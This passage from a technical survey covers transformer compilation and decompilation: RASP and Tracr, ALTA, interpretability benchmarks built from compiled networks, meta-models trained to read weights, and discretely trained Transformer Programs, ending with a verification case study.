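Some of the limits come from RASP. It was designed for tasks with one definite output at each position, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Circuits in real models often work by making some tokens a little more likely and others less so, and RASP has no way to describe this. Its selectors are also strictly on or off, although real heads can spread their attention unevenly. (Later dialects, including C-RASP and the D-RASP of Huang and colleagues, use different sets of operations.)

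Other limits come from the translation into weights. RASP lets a programmer combine two selectors with "and" or "or", but Tracr does not accept such combinations. Adding the scores of two selectors works for "and", because only positions that meet both conditions score 2. Adding fails for "or", because positions that meet one condition should receive as much attention as those that meet both, but they score 1 instead of 2, and after multiplication by 100 they receive almost none. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from special cases, no other query-key matrix solves this when the variables occupy separate subspaces. A programmer can get around the problem by merging variables into pairs, but two variables with 10 values each then need 100 slots instead of 20.

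Compiled networks also lack layer normalization, and they waste space by reserving slots for a variable even in layers that don't use it. Lindner and colleagues think a better compiler could fix many of these problems, but they expect full language models will likely never be compiled this way. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

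Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and said that such models can't be realized in any programming language. Taken literally, this is false, since a Python file containing the weights is a program. Their point was that RASP is for solutions people know how to write down. Their argument doesn't settle whether someone could extract a readable program that nobody would have been able to write.

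### ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that overcome two of Tracr's restrictions. ALTA programs can contain loops, which the compiler implements by using the same weights in every layer. Running the network for more layers repeats the loop, and a program can specify a condition for stopping.

One of their programs computes the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Each position starts with its own digit as its parity, and only the first position is marked as done. In each layer, if a position is not done but its left neighbor is, it combines their parities (1 if they differ, 0 if they are the same) and is marked as done. For the input 1, 0, 1, the parities become 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last entry, 0, is the parity of the whole string.

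ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules. When an MLP's output depends on several variables, Tracr makes an entry for every combination of their values. Checking whether five letters form a word from a list of 1,000 would take Tracr about 11.9 million entries ($26^5$), but ALTA needs only one rule per word. Shaw and colleagues also wrote an ALTA program for SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, yet the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The network solves every example in the benchmark, although the longest ones take up to 512 layers.

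Ordinary training did not find these solutions. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The networks classified some longer strings correctly, but failed when a string had more 1s than any training string. Another ALTA program counts the 1s with a single attention head, then looks up in a table whether the count is odd. It would behave the same way if its table stopped at the largest count in the training data. This program has 31 rules, compared with 7 for the step-by-step program, but needs only one layer. The networks' behavior therefore fits the program with fewer layers better than the one with fewer rules, although this doesn't prove that the networks contained that program.

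ALTA is also used in theoretical work. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which studies how briefly a transformer can be described, modifies ALTA's compiler to produce fewer weights. For example, the modified compiler stores a yes-or-no variable as one number instead of two. The paper's proofs depend on such reductions.

### Compiled networks as test cases

The main practical use of Tracr has been to test interpretability methods, since a compiled network comes with its program.

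*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, though one uses 43, and the largest networks have 2.7 million parameters. The researchers had hoped that language models would write the programs, but RASP was too unfamiliar to the models of the time. With five attempts at each program, GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 right (56 percent), compared with 96 percent when it could use Python. The researchers wrote more than half of the collection by hand.

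Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so failure on TracrBench counts against it. Success is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, because compiled weights are sparse and simple. The same caution applies to attempts to invert Tracr by training a second network on compiled examples.

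Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the test networks more realistic without losing the known answer. The collection has 86 transformers. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs, 59 of which come from TracrBench, and the other implements a simplified circuit from GPT-2 that works out which name should complete a sentence. Gupta and colleagues trained new networks from scratch to follow the same steps as the compiled ones.

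Their method swaps activations. Suppose one head in the compiled histogram network does the counting, and researchers assign this job to a particular head in the new network. They run both networks on "abaa", but in each one they replace the counting head's output with its output on a different string, such as "abbb". They train the new network to give the same answer as the compiled one after the swap. Repeating this for many inputs and components makes each part of the new network do its assigned job.

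An earlier version of this method let the unassigned components affect the output too, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty whenever swapping the activations of an unassigned component changed the answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks, and they used them to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas earlier tests had left it uncertain which was better.

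InterpBench has two gaps as a test for decompilers. The known answer specifies which head or MLP does each job, but not how the network encodes its variables. Each network also performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves too few features for superposition to appear.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) used the same technique to study whether two networks run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and trained 100 variants of each. Four programs sort the list first and two rely on counting. Their measure, which compares the networks' internal representations, distinguished the six programs even though all the networks did the same task. Average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01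 between sorting and counting programs. If the measure also works on ordinarily trained networks, researchers could use it to check a decompiled program by compiling it and comparing the result with the original network.

### Compilers in 2026

More recent compilers aim to make transformers run software. In March 2026, the company Percepta described a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C code can be compiled into. The transformer takes a program as input and writes the result of each instruction as new tokens. It has only seven layers and uses 36 numbers per position. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, reports that it runs at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and can execute millions of steps correctly. Running a Sudoku solver, it solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

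The network has no memory that it can overwrite, so it has to find stored values by looking back through its own output. Each head uses keys and queries with only two numbers. A value stored at address $j$ can have the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and a lookup of address $i$ can use the query $(i, 1)$. Their dot product is

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2,$$

which is largest when $j = i$. Two-dimensional keys also make it possible to find the best match geometrically, without checking every earlier token, so the time per lookup grows only with the logarithm of the output's length.

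Decompiling this network would recover the interpreter, but not the Sudoku solver, which is in the input. Tzamos suggests that programs could also go directly into the weights, and Percepta has published a code library for doing this.

Other researchers add compiled parts to existing language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) points out that Tracr's constructions don't fit current models, which normalize their vectors, encode positions differently and leave out the constant terms that Tracr's MLPs need. Normalization is a particular problem because it multiplies every variable by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's compiler stores a known reference value next to the variables. Normalization rescales them all by the same factor, so the ratio of each variable to the reference stays the same.

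Sah used this to add circuits for six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication to two language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, without training. The circuits account for less than 0.06 percent of the weights. On 1,200 problems, the models got 99.17 and 100 percent right, compared with 42.2 and 61.7 percent for versions fine-tuned on 12,800 examples.

The AI models that wrote the Breakout networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* used a similar but informal method. They first decided what each hidden unit should compute, then chose weights that compute it.

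A compiler can even take a trained language model as its source. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, compiled a small story generator into 40 extra layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a conversational model. They trained the generator with whole-number weights and neurons that are either on or off, because an MLP can reproduce such a neuron exactly. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $\theta$ its threshold, both whole numbers, then

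$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta)$$

is 1 when $z$ is at least $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. In the tested runs, the compiled generator produced exactly the same characters as the original. The restrictions probably cost it some quality, since it predicted text less well than a small conventional model, needing 1.145 bits per character against 0.894.

Lindner and colleagues' prediction was about compiling language models from readable programs, so this result doesn't contradict it. Chawla and Dhiman instead started from a network with 5.7 million nonzero weights, and translating it exactly into another network made it no easier to read.

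## Training a second network to decompile the first

Tracr can compile a short RASP program into weights in a fraction of a second, so researchers can produce as many matching pairs of programs and weights as they like. They can use these pairs to train a second network to take weights as input and produce RASP. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) uses the term "meta-model" for a network that takes another network's parameters as input.

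Tracr compiles programs using fixed rules, and Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that a programmer could write a procedure to reverse them without machine learning. But this procedure would be useless on a network that didn't come from Tracr. The argument for training a decompiler is that it might eventually generalize to networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent.

### Learning from random programs

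Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 pairs. No collection of RASP programs was anywhere near that large, so they generated programs at random:

1. Start with a pool of variables that contains only `tokens` and `indices`.
2. Pick a RASP operation at random, favoring those that are common in handwritten programs.
3. Fill in its inputs with random variables of the right type from the pool, and add the result to the pool.
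4. After a while, start removing variables from the pool once an operation has used them. The pool then shrinks until one variable is left, which is the program's output.

The researchers discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly. According to *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the project, this filtering removed most of the programs, and the rest may not cover the range of possible programs well. The remaining programs had 5 to 12 lines.

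Thurnherr and Riesen then converted the weights and code in each pair into tokens. Each weight matrix becomes one token containing all its entries, followed by a few numbers for its shape, position and function in the network. Each line of code becomes four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs. For example, the line `hist = selector_width(same)` becomes `selector_width`, `same` and two empty tokens.

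The decompiler is a transformer modeled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Its encoder processes all the weight tokens together. Its decoder then produces the program one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the program tokens it has already produced.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new random programs in two ways. In one test, they gave the decoder the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. In the other, they let it continue from its own output, as it would have to in real use.

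| Decompiled program | Given correct earlier tokens | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The decoder did better on two of the three measures when it continued from its own output than when it was given the correct previous lines. The likely reason is that independent lines can come in either order. Suppose the original program has line A before line B, but the decoder predicts B first. If it is then given A as the correct first line, it predicts B again, so A never appears in its output and the program may not run. If it continues from its own output instead, it can write A after B, which works just as well.

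Other outputs differed from the original but did the same thing. One program used the absolute value of a variable where the original replaced negative values with zero. The variable was a count, so it was never negative and both operations left it unchanged.

The 73 percent figure is impressive, but random programs are a somewhat forgiving test. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs as at least one other on 1,000 inputs, so a decompiler can often match the function without recovering the algorithm. About 5 percent had exact duplicates, so some test programs may also have been in the training data. Baker generated programs in a similar way and found that they often gave the same output for every input. The blog post reports that the decompiler could also recover more complex functions, but gives no figures. Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench programs would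 be a more informative test because people checked them.

Increasing the data from 50,000 to about 550,000 examples raised the share of exact matches from about 15 percent to 30.6 percent. More than a month of trying other architectures and encodings on a simpler version of the task had brought no reliable improvement.

Even a correct decompilation can be hard to follow. Thurnherr and Riesen say it can take a person minutes to work out what one of these short programs does, and the blog post compares RASP to assembly code, which is only one step above binary.

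### Longer programs

Baker trained a decompiler with 774 million parameters on about 900,000 compiled networks, whose programs had up to 15 lines. It predicted 73 percent of tokens correctly but only 0.4 percent of whole programs. If each token were correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a program with $n$ tokens would be entirely correct with probability $p^n$. For a program of 40 tokens,

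$$0.97^{40} \approx 0.30, \qquad 0.73^{40} \approx 0.000003.$$

A decompiler therefore has to get nearly every token right to reproduce many whole programs. Baker's result is better than this formula predicts because the errors were not independent. If the decompiler left out a line, every later line moved up one place and counted as wrong, even if it was otherwise correct.

The order of the lines was a problem here too. Trying every way of matching the lines of two 15-line programs would take about 1.3 trillion comparisons (15!), so Baker sorted the lines by how many steps they were from the input. The decompiler learned this order well, but it predicted all the tokens at once, so it could not adjust later lines to fit earlier ones. Baker expected predicting the tokens one at a time to help.

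Elementwise operations were the hardest to recover. Tracr can put two of them in the same MLP, and in one typical example the decompiler found only one, even though the weights were clean compiler output.

Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, also worked with colleagues on generating RASP from compiled networks. Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024) describes this work as an exception in a field where most research has predicted simpler properties, such as a network's accuracy or training settings.

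### From compiled weights to trained ones

Compiled weight matrices are mostly zeros, with the other entries arranged in lines and triangles, whereas trained matrices are dense and look almost random. A decompiler could therefore do well by recognizing patterns specific to Tracr's output, without learning anything that applies to other networks. The forum post *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* makes this objection, arguing that the method works only because its training examples were compiled from source code.

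One reason to take the objection seriously is that the same computation can appear in the weights in many different ways. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change what it computes, so an MLP with 16 neurons has about 21 trillion (16!) equivalent arrangements. Tracr chooses one by rule, whereas gradient descent can end up at any of them. Gradient descent can also rotate the residual stream, which spreads each variable over many numbers.

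Training on more realistic examples is difficult because researchers need to know the right answer for each one. As Atkinson points out, researchers who already knew the property they wanted to predict would not need a meta-model. Baker avoided this problem by starting from known programs and making the weights less artificial in two ways.

The first set consisted of compressed networks. Baker used the method of Lindner and colleagues to halve the size of the residual stream, then multiplied the trained compression matrix into the other weights. Baker needed about 20,000 processor-hours to make 150,000 of these networks, whereas one 12-thread machine could compile 800,000 ordinary ones in less than a day. For the other set, Baker initialized the weights randomly and trained all the weights to reproduce the outputs of each layer of a compiled network.

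| Kind of network | Number of networks | Tokens correct | Programs at least 70% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 900,000 | 73.0% | 58.4% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained from random weights | 71,000 | 60.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Baker considered 60 percent impressive for networks trained from scratch, and took it as a sign that transformers repeatedly learn the same basic components. But Baker trained separate decompilers for compiled and trained networks, so these results don't show that a decompiler can transfer from the first kind to the second. Baker suggested taking the decompiler for compiled networks and training it further on trained ones, but did not try this. Thurnherr and Riesen proposed adapting their decompiler to compressed networks, but tested it only on networks that Tracr produced.

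It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from more realistic weights. The more realistic datasets were much smaller, and the decompilers trained on them tended to memorize their examples. Baker suspected that random variation in the trained weights made each network easy to identify. More data might narrow the gap.

However, even Baker's most realistic networks were easier to decompile than ordinary ones, because training pushed every layer to follow a RASP program. An ordinary network only has to produce the right final output, so it may use an algorithm that no one would have thought to include in the decompiler's training data, as Weiss and colleagues' one-layer sorting network apparently did.

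Atkinson tested meta-models on networks that had learned their tasks without a program to imitate. He took an image classifier with 1.2 million weights and retrained about 400,000 of them so that the network recognized one of 1,000 kinds of object. He did this 60,000 times, then trained a meta-model to predict from the retrained weights which object each network recognized. At first, the meta-model's top ten guesses included the right object 47 percent of the time. Atkinson then added up to 400 copies of each network, with its neurons rearranged but its function unchanged. With these copies, the top ten guesses included the right object 86 percent of the time, and the first guess was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance.

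This is good evidence that a meta-model can extract meaningful information from trained weights. But the meta-model generalized poorly to networks trained to recognize two kinds of object. Its top ten predictions included at least one of the two kinds 56 percent of the time, but both only 8 percent of the time. Atkinson also scrambled some networks' neurons without moving the weights attached to them, which should have ruined the networks' behavior. The meta-model still often predicted what the original network had recognized, so it must have relied partly on the overall statistics of the weights rather than on what the network computed.

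Predicting a label is also much easier than writing a program. Even so, it took more than 100,000 examples to distinguish small recurrent networks that accept any string of a's from those that accept only strings with an even number of a's.

### Running a transformer from its weights

A decompiler has to read the individual weights and also work out what they compute together. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) helps separate these two problems by training Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. Each transformer had one layer, 8 numbers per position in its residual stream and 16 MLP neurons, and sorted four-token inputs into ten classes. It had about 2,000 weights, not counting the vectors for its vocabulary.

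Kabra and colleagues gave the language model each row of each weight matrix as one token, labeled with its matrix. They supplied new networks at every training step so the model could not memorize them.

They began with a basic operation, multiplying a matrix by a vector. The model had to identify which entry of the result was largest. Its accuracy stayed near 10 percent, no better than chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92 percent. Without the labels, the model never learned the operation.

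Next, they trained the model to work through a whole MLP in a single pass, which means computing

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h),$$

where $h$ is the incoming residual stream and GELU is a smooth version of ReLU. Accuracy stopped at 45 percent. The reason was that $h$ is also part of the answer. Suppose $h$ alone gives class A a score of 5 and class B a score of 3. The MLP can put B ahead of A only by adding over 2 points more to B than to A, so guessing A without looking at the MLP will often be right. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier that used only $h$ was right 45.1 percent of the time. The language model had learned to do the same, and was ignoring the matrices that it was supposed to read.

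They then had the language model do one matrix multiplication per pass, with five passes for each run of the small transformer. Ordinary code did the rest, such as normalizing the vectors, applying GELU and adding results to the residual stream. Accuracy rose to 99.0 percent on transformers the model had not seen.

The model could read the weights well enough to use them one matrix at a time, so the main obstacle was chaining several operations in one pass. This limit may not apply to general-purpose language models that can write out intermediate steps or run code. The 99 percent accuracy is also limited evidence for decompilation, because the outside code already contained the transformer's architecture and the model only had to do multiplication, which a computer can do exactly without a language model. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication is trivial, and say they wanted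 to find out whether a language model could learn to work with weights at all. Their system predicts the output for a given input, but it doesn't explain what the multiplications accomplish together, for example that a head and an MLP count matching letters.

The 45 percent result is also a reason to be cautious about Baker's token accuracies. It could have looked like partial success if Kabra and colleagues had not compared it with a method that ignored the MLP's weights. Baker reports no such comparison, and some tokens, such as the placeholders for unused inputs, are easy to guess without any weights.

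Kabra and colleagues also trained a version of the model to screen networks for anomalies by answering questions about their weights, but reusing parts of the simulator made it less accurate overall.

Size is another obstacle for all these methods. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a language model with 1 billion parameters would need a decompiler with 1 trillion. In *Weight Oracles*, the ratio is about 1.5 million to one. Kabra and colleagues expect that putting all of a network's weights into a language model's input will become impractical beyond a few million parameters. The forum post on meta-models suggests reading individual layers or attention heads instead. That would make the input smaller, but the meta-model would still need examples of trained layers or heads with known programs.

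## Training transformers that convert directly into code: Transformer Programs

A decompiler for ordinary networks must handle whatever weights gradient descent produces. The alternative is to restrict training so that it can only produce weights with an obvious translation into code. Friedman and colleagues did this with networks they call Transformer Programs. The design fixes the kinds of operation a program can contain, and training determines which variables each operation uses and what it does with them.

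### Variables, heads and lookup tables

As in Tracr, every variable has its own part of the residual stream. Most variables are categorical, with one slot for each of $k$ possible values. The stream begins with two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head appends another, so no component can change another's output.

A head has three switches, which select the variables it uses as query, key and value. Its matching rule is a $k \times k$ table with a single 1 in each row, which pairs each query value with one key value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the start token if there is none. Because it attends to exactly one position, it outputs a copy of that position's value rather than a mixture of values.

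Friedman and colleagues' first example is a two-layer network with one attention head per layer. Its input alternates letters and digits and ends in a letter, and it has to output the digit that followed that letter earlier. For the input "a1b2b2a", the correct output is 1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Previous token (first head) | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

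The first head learned to use position as both query and key. Its rule pairs each position with the one before it, so the head labels every position with the previous token. The second head uses the token as its query and this label as its key, and its rule pairs each letter with itself. From the final "a", it finds the position labeled "a" and copies that position's token, 1. The network made no errors on held-out examples. In the Python version, each rule is a series of `if` statements, one for each query value or group of values.

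Some heads count instead of copying, adding up a number over the matching positions much like RASP's `selector_width`. Each MLP reads two variables and writes a new categorical one. Two categorical variables with 8 values each have only 64 combinations, so the conversion procedure can try them all and write the MLP as a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer uses short formulas instead of lookup tables. Finally, a classifier gives each possible answer a score for every variable, adds up each answer's scores, and outputs the answer with the highest total. Its weights are decimal numbers, so this part of the program is not discrete.

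The matching rules can't express some useful attention patterns, such as attending to every smaller number, which the usual RASP program for sorting relies on. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches per row, accuracy was about the same, but the programs were harder to understand.

### From soft choices to hard ones

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, which doesn't work for a switch that has to be in one position or another. Training therefore starts with soft choices. Each option $i$ has a learned score $z_i$, and its weight is

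$$p_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise that encourages exploration and $\tau$ is the temperature. This method is called Gumbel-softmax, after the distribution of the noise.

Suppose a head can read either the token, with a score of 2, or the position, with a score of 1. Without the noise, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 58 and 42 percent, so the head reads a blend. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 73 and 27 percent, and at 0.01 the token gets practically all the weight. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, then fixed every choice at its most likely option.

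The resulting Python is functionally identical to this final, discrete network. It need not match the soft network from earlier in training.

### Performance on algorithms and text

Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven tasks from the original RASP work. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The conversion procedure shortened the code by merging branches and removing unreachable ones.

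| Task | Tokens correct | Lines of code | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100.0% | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Frequency ranking | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

The double histogram gives, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. Frequency ranking lists the distinct tokens from most to least common, so "abbc" becomes "bac". The line counts include basic library functions, but 160 lines is still a lot for a histogram, which takes two lines of RASP.

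Standard transformers were more accurate on most of the tasks. The gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and reached more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

The low accuracy seems to come more from training than from the restrictions. Reversing a string takes two layers with one head each, and Friedman and colleagues knew a solution that fits their design. When they trained such a network from random weights on strings of up to 16 tokens, it got only 23 to 24 percent of tokens right. When they set the heads and the MLP's choice of inputs to the known solution before training, two of three runs reached 99.9 percent and the third reached 80.8 percent. When they set all of these except the second head's choice of variables, accuracy fell to 14 to 20 percent.

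Representing each word in real text with a single variable would be impractical because the variable might need 10,000 values, so the network learns to describe each word with several categorical variables of 32 or 64 values each. On a standard test of finding names of people, places and organizations in Reuters news stories, the best program had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed names and false alarms) of 76.1. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Both networks were small and started from the same pretrained word vectors, so this is not a comparison with a large language model.

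Friedman and colleagues also trained programs to classify sentences.

| Accuracy on | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The programs come close to standard transformers on these four classification tasks, but three of the tasks are a poor test of either model. A classifier that ignores word order does almost as well on those three, so they barely require attention heads. Only question classification clearly benefits from context, and there the program scored 3 points below the standard transformer.

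### Variants and reproductions

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) introduces three changes to try to make training more reliable and programs shorter. Late in training, it replaces softmax with a function that can give unlikely options a weight of exactly zero. It also lets heads blend the matching rule with a continuous score when the rule is uncertain, and adds position information to the numbers that counting heads sum.

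In their experiments, accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.44 to 80.80 percent, while program length fell from 1,334 to 894 lines. For question classification, length fell from 5,520 to 827 lines, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2 to 83.6 percent. They count active rules and operations as lines, so these figures can't be compared with Friedman and colleagues' line counts. The blending also makes exact conversion less certain, because if a head still mixes in a continuous score at the end of training, a yes-or-no matching rule alone won't reproduce its attention.

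Their largest improvement was on the double histogram, from 66.78 to 91.81 percent. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40 percent with the original method. Two groups of students reran the original code, and their results differed just as widely. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, in *Reproduction Blog*, got 64.11 percent, while Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, got 99.67 percent.

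Chance probably explains much of this. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained programs on the double histogram task from five random starting points, and the share of inputs answered entirely correctly ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 percent. On frequency ranking, the adaptive method averaged 64.98 percent of tokens correct, compared with 81.78 percent for the original method. They used their own implementation of the adaptive method, which may differ from Lai-Dang and colleagues' in ways that matter, but the result makes the method's advantage doubtful.

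Oosterlaar and colleagues also tested length generalization. For most tasks, they used inputs up to 10 tokens longer than any in training. The histogram programs did about as well on the longer inputs. On most other tasks accuracy dropped, though it dropped less when the training data had included a wider range of lengths. The researchers had hoped to tell from the code whether the networks that generalized had learned the real algorithm, but left this to future work because the code was too hard to interpret.

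### Complete answers and lost accuracy

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs reported the share of individual tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues also measured sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which the whole answer is correct. They trained 2,160 networks on nine tasks, including addition of one- and two-digit numbers, and kept the best one for each task. They then changed the training data or the network size for several tasks and searched for remaining errors.

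| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | After changes | Error found afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | No |
| Sort | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | No |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100.00% | No |
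| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

(The 57.60 percent is for a soft network on a test set with more ties, so it isn't directly comparable with the 16.45 percent.)

The addition network got three quarters of tokens right but almost no sums, partly because the token score also counts filler. The answer to 19 + 22 has two digits, and three more positions contain a filler marker. A network that produced the filler and one correct digit would score 80 percent on this problem without solving it. Even after the improvements, the addition program's answer to 19 + 22 was 31.

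Accuracy can also fall sharply during conversion. After 71 passes through the data, one addition network got 90.50 percent of whole answers right while its choices were still soft. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted at that point got only 14.16 percent right, even though its test was more lenient because it ignored filler. Accuracy fell because later components had adapted to blended inputs, such as 58 percent of one variable and 42 percent of another, and conversion replaced each blend with a single variable.

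Continuing to train at lower temperatures helped, but the network still ended at 56.12 percent, well below its peak. The double histogram had the same problem. With improved training data, all five networks exceeded 99.89 percent while soft, but their final scores were 32, 92, 77, 97 and 100 percent. The exact match between the Python and the final network is therefore a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the final network may already have lost much of what training found.

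### Seven 4s

One histogram program answered every example in its test set correctly. Its inputs were one to seven numbers, each from 0 to 5. Lee and colleagues checked it with an existing verification tool based on Z3, a solver that determines whether any set of values can satisfy a list of logical constraints. The procedure is as follows:

1. Translate the discrete network into constraints that link each possible input to its output.
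2. Add a constraint that the output is wrong according to the definition of the task.
3. Have Z3 search for an input that satisfies all the constraints.
4. Run the extracted Python on that input. If the answer is wrong, the error is real. Otherwise, exclude the input and search again, up to 20 times.

The search found the input 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4. The correct answer is 7 at every position, but the program returned 6.

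Lee and colleagues read the code and found that the program had counted correctly but failed in its last step, an error that looks like a miscount from the outputs alone. The relevant matching rule pairs each 4 with every position containing a 4, including its own, and the sum over the matches is 7. But the classifier chooses from a list of answers taken from the training data, and that list contained only the numbers 1 to 6. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs require a 7, and none of them were in the training set. Random tests usually miss these inputs too because they are so rare.

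The remedy was to add training examples in which one number occurs many times, including inputs made up of a single repeated number. This added 7 to the list of answers. Lee and colleagues then retrained the whole network from five random starting points, and none of the five resulting networks made an error on any of the 335,922 inputs.

The missing label caused only some of the failures. Before the change, a histogram network trained from a different starting point failed on 42 inputs. Six of these required a 7, but the other 36 had a number that occurred six times, and 6 was already on the list. So the additional examples must also have corrected some of the classifier's weights.

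A similar remedy mostly failed for sorting. The original program turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Adding inputs with many repeats fixed those errors but caused others, and average failures rose from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of examples, Lee and colleagues got one network that made no errors.

Verification is also limited to short inputs. For the double histogram, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check inputs of six numbers plus a start token. With one more number, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 inputs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, instead learn programs in C-RASP from examples and verify them with model checkers.

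### How readable the programs are

The histogram case is the best evidence that readable code is useful to an auditor. The verifier could find the error without readable code, but the code let a person see that the counting was correct and the list of answers was incomplete. Small programs can be easy to follow throughout. Sochirca and colleagues trained a one-layer program to move every character one place to the left, with the first character moving to the end. One of its heads attends to the next position.

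The retrained histogram program is less straightforward because it adds up scores, whereas a programmer would simply output the count. For seven 4s, the count of 7 favors the answer 6 over the answer 7. The program also adds the counts at all seven matching positions to get 49, and this sum favors 7 strongly enough to outweigh everything else. The final scores are 67.8 for 7 and 54.4 for 6. Every step is visible, and exhaustive testing shows that the method works, but a reader can't find a simple reason in the code for why it works.

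Frequency ranking is much worse. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the original program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position and found a head that correctly counts four 4s. The classifier multiplies this count by a different learned weight for each possible answer.

| Score at the second position | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
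|---|---|---|
| From the count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| From everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Including the count changes the result from a narrow win for 3 to an easy win for 4. This doesn't explain what the weights of about −2.15 and −0.36 are for, or how the program ranks numbers in general. Later components also use the count, so it may also have indirect effects.

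The program from the improved training run has the same kind of fault. It returns 4, 1, 1 for this input because a correct count of the 3s lowers the score for 3 and raises the score for 1. At the second position, the score for 1 is higher than the score for 4 by less than 0.005, so a reader who rounds the weights to two decimal places would miss the difference.

The two programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, not counting the classifier's weights, and each has 96 attention heads and MLPs. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but did not recover either program's algorithm.

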